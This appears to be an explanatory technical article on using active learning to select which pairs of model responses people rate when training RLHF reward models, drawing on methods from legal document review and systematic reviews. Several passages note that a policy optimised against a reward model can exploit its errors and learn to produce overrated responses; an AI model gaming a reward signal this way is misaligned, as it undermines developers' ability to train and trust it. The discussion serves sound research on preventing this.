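# Active learning for choosing which model outputs people rate, and how it affects the reward model

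## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any response to a prompt. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Active learning is a more general machine learning method for when labels cost money. It uses the model trained so far to choose which examples people should label next. In RLHF, this means an algorithm chooses which pairs of responses the raters see, rather than leaving the choice to chance or habit.

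RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining on internet text into imitation of good example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is the main method in preference fine-tuning, which deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

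### Why somebody has to choose

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it can write far more responses to prompts than people can read. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the number of possible labels grows quickly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models. Thirty responses make 435 possible pairs, and the paper's proposed selection methods choose one of them for labelling. Labelling every pair for 60,000 prompts, roughly the size of the paper's main dataset, would take about 26 million comparisons.

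Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead of people. AI labels cost under a cent each, according to Lambert, but they don't fully solve the shortage of labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but don't lean in any one direction, while AI labels are consistent and can repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset. Some recent work therefore sends the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge, which still requires deciding which cases are hard.

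Researchers have had to choose which outputs people compare since they first used human comparisons to train deep neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on comparisons of video clips lasting one or two seconds. Raters took three to five seconds over each pair and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. The team used active learning to pick the pairs. They trained several versions of the reward model and sent raters the clips on which the versions' predictions varied most.

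Much larger language-model projects have described simpler ways of choosing comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, describes a procedure, aimed at variety, in which raters wrote their own prompts and compared responses from two variants of the model. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way. This is still an implicit choice of which comparisons get labels, and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) argues that the choice crucially affects what follows.

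### From prompt to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the standard sequence of steps to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The team gathered 33,000 prompts for the reward model, some from users of OpenAI's models and some from its own raters. It screened the users' prompts for near-duplicates and took no more than 200 from any one user. Policies then generated four to nine responses to each prompt. Most of these responses came from policies trained only to imitate human-written answers.

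A rater ranked the responses. A ranking of four contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, but the comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all of one prompt's comparisons in the same training step prevented this. The number of labels may therefore overstate how much data there is, since a reward model presumably learns less from 36 comparisons among nine responses than from 36 comparisons on 36 different prompts.

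The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparison labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and on which two reasonable raters may differ. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

The team fitted the reward model to these choices and then optimised the policy against it, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. From here on the reward model's score stands in for the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the aim of this step as finding the policy π that maximises

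E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response to it from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this step. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Liu and colleagues explain that without this term, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

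This last step makes some errors in the reward model much worse than others. If the reward model underrates a good response, the policy produces fewer like it, which is a limited loss. But if the reward model badly overrates some odd kind of response that was rare in the training data, optimisation pushes the policy towards such responses, and they soon stop being rare in its outputs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

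To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works on the same principle as Elo ratings in chess. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

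The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by shifting all scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

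Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. With N comparisons, that is the same as minimising

L = −(1/N) · Σ log σ( r(xᵢ, preferredᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ) )

Suppose again that the model scores A 1 point above B, which gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Each rating changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other outcome, so picking A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and picking B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These updates cancel out on average when raters choose A 73% of the time. If many people judged this one pair, and the model were free to fit it, the gap would therefore settle where the predicted probability equals the share of people who chose A.

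Developers typically build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number. Every comparison updates the same parameters, so the model can't fit each pair separately, and a label on one pair changes the scores of responses that no rater has seen. This lets the model learn from a tiny share of the possible comparisons, but it also means that the choice of comparisons matters.

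The formula assumes that each response has a single reward shared by all raters, but Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. It also assumes that the rate of mistakes falls toward zero as the difference in reward between two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues didn't accept this and built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

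Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). When this expression replaces r in the Bradley–Terry loss, the constant cancels, and minimising the loss trains the policy.

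### Active learning

All of this takes the comparisons as given. Active learning deals with how to get them. Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of course slides, describes it as picking the example whose label would improve the model most, and separates two settings. In the stream-based setting, examples arrive one at a time and are lost if nobody labels them. In the pool-based setting, a large stock of unlabelled examples sits waiting, and the algorithm can look through all of it before choosing. Work on comparisons of model responses mostly has this second form:

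1. Assemble a pool of unlabelled comparisons.
2. Apply a selection rule, a procedure that scores the items in the pool and decides which ones people label.
3. Collect the labels.
4. Refit the reward model on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Nobody can know in advance how much a label will improve the model, so every selection rule relies on a proxy. The simplest is the model's own uncertainty. Uncertainty selection can choose the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, or those on which several versions of the reward model disagree. These two methods don't always pick the same pairs, since a model can be unsure because it has seen too little data or because people disagree about which output is better.

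The natural baseline for active learning is random selection from the same pool. Researchers hope that a model that helps choose its own training data can reach a given accuracy with substantially fewer labels than one trained on a random sample, an idea that IEEE's *Active learning* traces to a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles. Random selection is a serious alternative because it needs no model or extra computing, and on average the labelled sample resembles the pool.

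"Random" selection can mean different things. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, every prompt gets a label, and the random baseline draws two of that prompt's 30 responses. The selection rules there differ only in which responses they choose to compare. A project could also let the rule choose among prompts, and a random baseline would then have to draw prompts at random too.

The loop also runs more slowly in practice than in theory. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data vendor, worth around half a million dollars, as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Under such a contract, developers have perhaps five chances to use earlier results to select new comparisons, and they must select a whole week's comparisons each time.

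### Four sets of comparisons

A reward model can be accurate on one collection of comparisons and inaccurate on another. Treating these collections as the same causes much confusion, so four of them need separate names.

- The pool holds the unlabelled comparisons from which the selection rule chooses. Developers create it when they choose prompts and sample responses to them.
- The selected set holds the comparisons that the rule chose and people labelled. It is the reward model's training data.
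- The audit set holds labelled comparisons that developers keep out of training and use to measure the reward model's errors.
- The policy's responses after optimisation are the ones it writes once training against the reward model has changed it.

Randomly selected comparisons resemble the pool they came from, while uncertainty selection deliberately picks a set that differs from it. Filtering comparisons after labeling can also make the set differ from the pool. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published methods, an early Anthropic project dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest degree of preference. Such a filter removes near-ties, which are roughly the pairs that uncertainty selection tends to pick.

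The make-up of the audit set matters just as much, because a reward model's measured accuracy depends on the mix of clear and close pairs. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch of Llama 2 comparisons for testing. On the safety test data, its safety reward model matched the raters' choice in 94.3% of the pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but in only 55.3% of those where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, which is little better than chance.

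The responses after optimisation are the hardest of the four to cover, because they don't exist yet when raters label the first comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model was trained mostly on responses from policies that had not yet been optimised, then had to score responses from a policy that its own scores were changing. Meta's team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses shift, so it gathered new comparisons from the latest version before each further round of training. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

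The target distribution is the range of prompts and responses on which the reward model has to be right. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, this range has to include the responses the policy will learn to write. A random sample represents the pool it was drawn from but may represent the target distribution rather badly. Random selection therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward model, and a rule that selects a sample unlike the pool could in principle match the target distribution better or worse.

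Choosing comparisons actively raises two questions. The first is whether existing methods carry over. Lawyers and medical reviewers have long used active learning to decide which of many thousands of documents an expert should read, but it is far from obvious that methods for sorting documents into relevant and irrelevant will work on pairs of responses from a policy that keeps changing. The second is whether selecting uncertain comparisons biases the reward model, making it systematically wrong about the pairs that were not selected.

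## How active learning chooses documents for experts, and what it assumes

When one company sues another in the United States, each side can demand the other's documents on the matters in dispute, and the other must make a reasonable search for them. This process, called discovery, can involve hundreds of thousands of documents, mostly emails and office files. Medical researchers face a similar job when they write a systematic review, which uses all the relevant published studies to answer a question, such as how accurate a blood test is. They run a deliberately broad database search and then screen the results by hand. This can mean assessing tens of thousands of documents, according to *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023).

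In both systematic reviews and legal document review, the collection exists before anyone starts reading, and most of what people read is irrelevant. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of relevant documents in systematic reviews ranges from below 1% to 35%. In legal collections it is often below 2%. The readers also have to be lawyers or trained researchers. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a Kansas case in which the whole process cost $791,700 for 322,524 documents, or about $2.45 each. Lambert gives a similar figure, a dollar or more, for a human preference label.

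Technology-assisted review is software that decides which documents people read and in what order. Most of it runs the loop of scoring, labelling and refitting described in the previous section.

### Likely documents or uncertain ones

Random selection does badly when relevant documents are rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the example of a category that covers 1 text in 1,000 and a budget of 500 labels. About 61% of random samples of that size would contain no member of the category, leaving the classifier with no positive examples to learn from.

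Search engines already used a method called relevance feedback, in which the user labels the documents that the current classifier scores as most likely to be relevant, the classifier learns from the labels, and the process repeats. Lewis and Gale instead proposed labelling the documents with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. They called this uncertainty sampling, and the uncertainty selection that people now propose for reward models comes from it.

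Suppose a classifier gives five unread documents probabilities of 0.97, 0.80, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.02 of being relevant, and an expert has time to label one. Relevance feedback picks the first document, and uncertainty sampling picks the third. If the classifier uses the logistic function, labels shift its scores by the same rule as in the Bradley–Terry model. When the predicted probability p is right, the average size of the shift is proportional to 2p(1 − p), which is about 0.06 for the first document and 0.50 for the third. A label on the third document should therefore change the classifier roughly eight times as much.

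Lewis and Gale tested the two rules on 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press. They defined ten categories, each covering between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines. Each run started with three examples of a category and added labels four at a time, up to 999 in total. They scored the resulting classifiers by F1 on 51,991 other headlines. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of relevant items that the classifier finds) with precision (the share of items it marks as relevant that are relevant).

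Uncertainty sampling beat relevance feedback in all ten categories. For stories about Burma, the average F1 was 0.65 with uncertainty sampling and 0.20 with relevance feedback. Most classifiers trained on random samples of about 1,000 headlines were very poor, and in some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same F1 as uncertainty sampling.

Some of the apparent 500-fold advantage of uncertainty sampling probably came from a classifier that used large training sets badly. In six of the ten categories, 999 chosen headlines produced a better classifier than all 319,463 did. For Burma, the classifier trained on the full set scored only 0.46. More correct labels shouldn't make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale suspected that their method kept too many words as features when it had a lot of data. The results also depended on luck, because when the three initial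 examples were unrepresentative of their category, uncertainty sampling took many rounds to start finding more examples of it.

### The 2014 comparison

Twenty years later, the computer scientist Gordon Cormack and the lawyer Maura Grossman ran what became the best-known test of these rules in legal review. Their paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, used eight review tasks, four from a public research competition and four from real legal matters. The collections held between 293,549 and 1,118,116 documents. A simulated reviewer gave each document the label that a human reviewer had given it earlier, even when that label was wrong.

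They compared three procedures, all with the same learning algorithm and all in batches of 1,000 documents:

- Continuous active learning starts from a keyword search, then uses relevance feedback for as long as the review lasts. Training and review are the same activity.
- Simple active learning starts from the same keyword search but trains by uncertainty sampling. At some point training stops, the classifier ranks the remaining documents, and people read down the list.
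- Simple passive learning trains on randomly selected documents, then stops and ranks in the same way.

Cormack and Grossman measured the total number of documents that people had to read, during training and afterwards, to find 75% of the relevant ones. For the two procedures that stop training, they used hindsight to pick the training-set size that minimised this total, which gave those procedures a large advantage. The table gives the results in thousands of documents.

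| Matter | Share relevant | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling, best stopping point | Random training, best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training came last in every matter. Uncertainty sampling nearly matched continuous active learning, but only when training stopped at the best moment. In matter 201, it needed 7,000 documents when training stopped at that moment and 237,000 when training stopped at 2,000 documents. A real review team can't know the best moment in advance, and it doesn't need to with continuous active learning.

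Continuous active learning's advantage over random training also seems to be larger when relevant documents are rarer, which matters a good deal for comparisons of model responses. In the four matters where more than 1% of documents were relevant, random training took two to three times as much reading as continuous active learning. In the other four, it took about eight to sixteen times as much, except in matter C. Eight matters are too few to establish a trend, but Cormack and Grossman likewise conjectured that the gap would shrink but not vanish in collections with a higher proportion of relevant documents.

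Relevance feedback did worse than uncertainty sampling in 1994 and better in 2014, but the two experiments measured different things. Lewis and Gale wanted a good classifier and discarded the labelled headlines. In a legal review, the goal is to find the relevant documents, and each classifier is used only to choose the next batch. Labelling a document with a predicted probability of 0.97 improves the classifier little, but the lawyers very probably need that document. Cormack and Grossman observed informally that uncertainty sampling did better than relevance feedback when training stopped well before the review was over.

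A reward model is on the classifier's side of this division, because labelled comparisons have little use beyond training it. The success of relevance feedback in legal review is therefore weak evidence for choosing the responses with the highest scores, and the 1994 result is the closer precedent.

Some lawyers objected that training documents had to be random, because a chosen set would be unrepresentative and would bias the classifier. This objection is central to the rest of the subject. Cormack and Grossman also addressed it, replying that a random set can cause bias too. If 1% of the emails and 1% of the spreadsheets are relevant in a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, a random training set of 1,100 documents would hold around 100 spreadsheets, and there is a 37% chance that none of those would be relevant. The classifier might then learn to treat all spreadsheets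 as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman found it hard to see how a similar bias could survive continuous active learning, which goes on until the relevant documents run out.

That reply is persuasive when reviewers read every document, but less so when someone uses the labels from an unfinished review to estimate something. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, trained a classifier on top-ranked documents and used its predictions for the unread ones to decide when 90% of the relevant documents had been found. The mix of relevant and irrelevant documents at the top of a ranking is quite different from the mix further down. On a collection of Enron emails, the rule stopped at 79% recall when the classifier gave all labels equal weight. Reweighting the two classes raised recall to 97%.

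### Language models as screeners

Continuous active learning is probably still the most widely used analytic method for legal review, according to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for discovery specialists. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) calls technology-assisted review commonplace for finding relevant documents, though many lawyers hesitate to use it to find legally privileged ones.

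A newer alternative is to have a language model read every document. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that does this for systematic reviews. The model receives the eligibility criteria and one abstract at a time, and returns a probability of inclusion, its reasons and the passages it relied on. Human reviewers then see this output beside the abstract. The method needs no training labels, so there is no training set to select.

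The most discussed legal test came in June 2026 from the law firm Redgrave, on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Keeling reported in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents with 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while a team of 24 people using active learning found 64% and took 1,123 hours. Relativity makes both tools.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argued that these recall figures measure different tasks. The active-learning workflow counted a document as found only if a contract lawyer had also marked it as relevant, and the contract lawyers often disagreed with the expert who had the final say on relevance. The AI's choices were not filtered this way. With the filter applied to both, active learning found 64% of the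 relevant documents and the AI 59.5%. Without it, active learning found 97.2% and the AI 88%, but the active-learning system had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and high recall is easy to reach when about three-quarters of the documents are selected. A more useful comparison is probably with a version of active learning that Cormack and Grossman had developed, which roughly matched the AI after training on 2,000 labelled documents. The AI's recall advantage therefore looks doubtful, though the saving in hours over a full human review seems real.

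Systematic reviewers are also cautious. *PARIS* (2026) cites a test in which 18 language models cut one reviewer's workload by between 33% and 93%, depending strongly on how the criteria were worded. Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for systematic reviews ask for human oversight and full reporting wherever AI makes or suggests judgements, in their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025).

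Even when machine labels are cheap, someone has to choose which of them people will check. The same is true when AI judges compare responses. Redgrave's expert reread 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant, and changed his mind on ten. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that nobody had the expert reread the documents he had marked relevant. His corrections could therefore only favour the AI.

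### Knowing when to stop

A review team needs to know when it has found enough relevant documents. The usual target is a level of recall, for instance 70% in some legal work or 95% in systematic reviews. But calculating recall requires the total number of relevant documents, which the team doesn't know.

Simple rules avoid the problem by ending the review when it turns up few relevant documents. A team might stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, but Bron and colleagues report that such rules often give low recall or save little work. The more rigorous approach is to label a random sample of the whole collection and use it to estimate the share of relevant documents the review has found. This takes a lot of labeling when relevant documents are rare. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that estimating recall to within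 five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the team has to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

A cheaper check is to sample only the documents that the review discarded without reading. Suppose a review has found 1,800 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. The team reads a random 2,000 of those and finds 4 relevant ones:

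- Share of the discarded documents that are relevant: 4 / 2,000 = 0.2%
- Estimated number missed: 0.2% × 100,000 = 200
- Estimated recall: 1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%

Lawyers call the first of these figures elusion. Even when elusion is only 0.2%, a large pile can contain a tenth of all the relevant documents. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only four documents. A 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.05% to 0.51%, which puts recall between 78% and 97%.

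A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes in the documents people read. ACEDS gives a hypothetical case with 250,000 documents marked relevant, 750,000 marked irrelevant and 4 million unread. Based on a sample of the unread documents alone, the estimated recall is 76%. The team then rechecks samples from the other two groups and estimates that 10% of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. This lowers the estimated recall to 37%. Similarly, in the Redgrave study, the estimated recall of the active-learning review was 100% based on the discard sample, but 64% based on the expert's random sample of the full collection. In April 2025 a federal court in New Jersey rejected a plan to rely on the discard sample alone and ordered sampling from the full set.

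Many teams re-estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate passes the target, which introduces another bias. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) showed that such reviews fall short of the target on average, because an estimate that is too high by chance can end the review early, while one that is too low only prolongs it. In the paper's simplest case, with a target of 50% and a sample of n relevant documents from a large collection, the expected recall is 0.5 × n / (n + 1), or about 45% when n is ten.

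Recall may be the wrong target if the documents serve some further purpose. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied reviews of how accurate medical tests are. Their better rule stops the search as soon as the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy figure lies entirely on one side of a threshold that matters for the decision. For false positive rates, the rule left 85% of the documents unread and found only 31% of the relevant studies, but the conclusion matched the one from all the evidence in 97% of cases. Some recall-based rules matched it every time but required much more reading.

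### Does the method carry over to model responses?

The argument for using active learning on reward models borrows most of its force from results like these. Its premises are roughly the following:

1. Unlabelled comparisons are plentiful and human labels are expensive.
2. The pool resembles the cases on which the finished model has to be right.
3. A partly trained model can pick out the comparisons whose labels would improve it most.
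4. Raters answer reliably enough for those labels to be informative.
5. A model that does well on the rest of the pool does its job.

If all five premises hold, a reward model trained on chosen comparisons should reach a given quality with fewer labels than one trained on random comparisons. Labels are also scarce for model responses, as the cost figures in the previous section show. The other four premises hold less well for model responses than for documents.

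The emails in a lawsuit stay mostly the same throughout the review, and the classifier has to be right only about them, but a pool of model responses goes out of date as training changes the policy. Continuous active learning copes with one kind of drift, since the easy documents run out and later classifiers have to find harder ones. But that drift happens within a fixed collection, whereas a policy can move to responses that nobody has sampled yet. The loop of scoring, labelling and refitting still works if developers sample fresh responses and redo the scoring in each round. The discard sample, a random sample of the leftovers, gives no assurance about responses generated after it was drawn.

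Lewis and Gale considered letting the learning algorithm write its own examples for people to label, but rejected the idea because people probably couldn't understand machine-written text. Language models now write text that people can understand. Unlike lawyers, who have a fixed set of emails to review, developers can therefore add to the pool by generating more responses of whatever kind the reward model handles badly.

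The next difference is that each item to label is a pair of responses. Sixteen responses to one prompt give 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs, so 10,000 prompts give 1.2 million. Scoring them all takes little compute, because the reward model gives each response one number and each pair then needs only a subtraction. Uncertainty sampling in its 1994 form therefore carries over almost unchanged. It selects the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, which are those with the smallest difference in reward.

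The chosen pairs may be very repetitive, though. If three responses have nearly equal scores, all three pairs among them rank as highly uncertain, and the answers to two of them often make the third largely predictable. Lewis and Gale chose four headlines at a time and thought one at a time would be ideal. A project with weekly deliveries chooses thousands of comparisons at a time, so it needs an extra rule to keep them varied.

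Relevance feedback doesn't carry over directly to pairs of responses, because no pair is "most likely to be relevant". A 95% chance that raters prefer A to B is the same prediction as a 5% chance that they prefer B to A, and the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The nearest equivalent is to choose individual responses with high scores and then pair each with another response.

Random selection also wastes fewer labels on pairs of responses than on documents. In a collection where 1 document in 1,000 is relevant, almost every randomly chosen document is labeled "irrelevant". In a random comparison, the rater prefers one response or the other, and either answer gives information about the difference in reward. The largest reductions in labeling in the document literature came mostly from collections where nearly all random labels were wasted, so there is little reason to expect reductions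 nearly as large for reward models. Rare kinds of prompt or response are still a problem, though. A random sample of comparisons may contain too few requests for dangerous advice in the form of a poem, for example, for the reward model to learn anything from them.

Document labels are noisy too, which makes it harder to compare raters' reliability with that of document reviewers. In the Redgrave data, the contract lawyers disagreed with 34% of the expert's "relevant" labels, and the expert disagreed with 61% of theirs. Because relevant documents were rare, these rates still imply that they agreed on about 90% of all documents. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%.

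The more important difference is probably that some disagreements between people rating model outputs can't be resolved. In document review, the request defines what counts as relevant, at least in principle, and a senior lawyer can settle a borderline case. But when two model responses are equally good, neither is the right choice, so raters will split and more labels will only confirm the split. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish such a tie from a pair that the reward model is uncertain about because it has too little relevant training data.

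The theory that inspired uncertainty sampling avoided this problem by assuming that the data contain no noise and that some classifier in the set under consideration is perfect. Its guarantee that error falls exponentially with the number of labels holds only under those conditions, which Lewis and Gale already called problematic for real tasks.

Active learning in general tolerates labels that are sometimes wrong. The simulated reviewers in the 2014 study made mistakes fairly often, and the method still worked. But each reviewer always gave the same document the same label, so the study didn't test anything like a pair on which people are evenly split. With preferences, it still makes sense to request ratings where the model has the most to learn, but a predicted probability near 0.5 is a much less reliable sign of where that is.

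A legal review ends when people have found enough of a finite set of relevant documents, such as 75% of them. There is no finite set of good comparisons, so recall can't be calculated and rules for stopping at a given recall don't apply. Continuous active learning also loses its main attraction, that every relevant document it finds is a success in itself, because a labeled comparison is useful only for what the reward model learns from it.

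Some of the practices used alongside document selection are still useful. Developers can label a random sample of the pairs that the selection rule passed over and measure the reward model's error on them (see the discussion of audits). If they test after every batch and stop at the first good result, they should expect the bias that Lewis and colleagues described. Fletcher and Stevenson's idea of stopping when more evidence wouldn't change the decision also carries over fairly naturally. A developer choosing between two policies could stop collecting labels when more are unlikely to change which one appears better.

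The last and most serious difference is how the model is used. In continuous active learning, a person reads every document the classifier selects. If the classifier overrates an irrelevant email, the reader wastes a minute on it and marks it as irrelevant, and the next classifier is slightly better. When developers optimise a policy against a reward model, nobody reads most of the responses, so overrated ones go uncorrected while the policy learns to write more of them. Lewis and Gale could test their classifiers on a random set of headlines because those headlines resembled the ones the classifiers would be used on. A reward model could pass the same kind of test and still fail on the responses the policy produces as it is optimised.

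This is partly a reason to return to relevance feedback, which labels the top-ranked documents. That is an inefficient way to train a classifier, but it exposes items that the classifier wrongly ranks at the top, and those are the errors that a policy exploits. Meta moved in this direction by repeatedly collecting comparisons for Llama 2, although the team chose responses by their source and not by their scores. A selection rule for reward models therefore has to find comparisons from which the model would learn a lot, among responses that the policy is likely to produce. Document reviewers could mostly keep these two goals separate.

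## What it means for a reward model to be uncertain

A predicted probability near 0.5 can mean either that raters are split or that the reward model has seen too little data. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. Suppose the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and then learns that one person said "duck". If the drawing is ambiguous, the prediction for the next person should stay at 0.5. If the drawing is plainly one animal and the network hadn't learned which, the prediction should jump towards "duck".

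Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more labels would remove. Label noise, which most papers call aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in raters' answers that would remain however many labels developers collected. A single predicted probability shows only total uncertainty, which combines the two.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs with the most total uncertainty. If every pair were equally noisy, these would also be the pairs with the most left to learn. But noise varies from pair to pair, because people nearly all agree on some, as when one response is in the wrong language, and split evenly on others.

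### Entropy, variance and mutual information

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, developers need more than one prediction for each pair. The usual source is an ensemble, a set of K reward models that all fit the same comparisons but differ in some random way. Member k predicts a probability pₖ that a rater will prefer A, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. Three measures are common:

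- Predictive entropy, H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄), measures total uncertainty. It is 1 bit when p̄ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p̄ approaches 0 or 1.
- Ensemble variance, (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)², measures how far the members disagree, and so estimates epistemic uncertainty.
- Mutual information, H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ), is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual members. It estimates how much one label would reveal about which members are right.

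The table works these out for four pairs and an ensemble of ten.

| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Five at 0.1, five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Five at 0.5, five at 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling scores the first two pairs equally because the average prediction for both is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. On the first pair, all ten members predict 0.5, so each member's entropy is also 1 bit, and the expected information from a label is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. On the second, each member predicts 0.1 or 0.9 and has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the expected information is 0.53 bits. If the rater picks A on the second pair, the members at 0.9 become nine times as plausible as those at 0.1, and the average prediction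 moves from 0.5 to 0.82. The same answer on the first pair favours no member over any other. Uncertainty sampling would also choose the first pair over the third, even though, of those two, only the third would provide information about which members are right.

Selecting by mutual information is called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), and it comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011). Houlsby and colleagues wanted to choose the label that would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer. But mutual information is symmetric, so learning the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters by as much, on average, as learning the parameters reduces uncertainty about the label. The second quantity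 can be calculated from the current model's predictions alone. They also showed that the method works for preferences if each pair is treated as a single item whose value is the difference between the two responses' values. They warned that selecting by entropy alone can keep returning to points where the labels are noisy.

All of this assumes that the ensemble represents the range of reward models consistent with the data. If its members are similar for some reason other than the data, mutual information will be low even on pairs from which the model could learn a lot.

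### Getting disagreement out of a large model

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models, each with a different random starting point and often a different random resample of the comparisons (a bootstrap). For large models, this takes a lot of computing resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead put ten small output layers, or heads, on one shared two-billion-parameter model. This left only 20,480 parameters to train and took 9.34 gigabytes, whereas ten separate copies would have taken roughly 90. The ten heads disagreed on benchmark pairs despite having the same training data.

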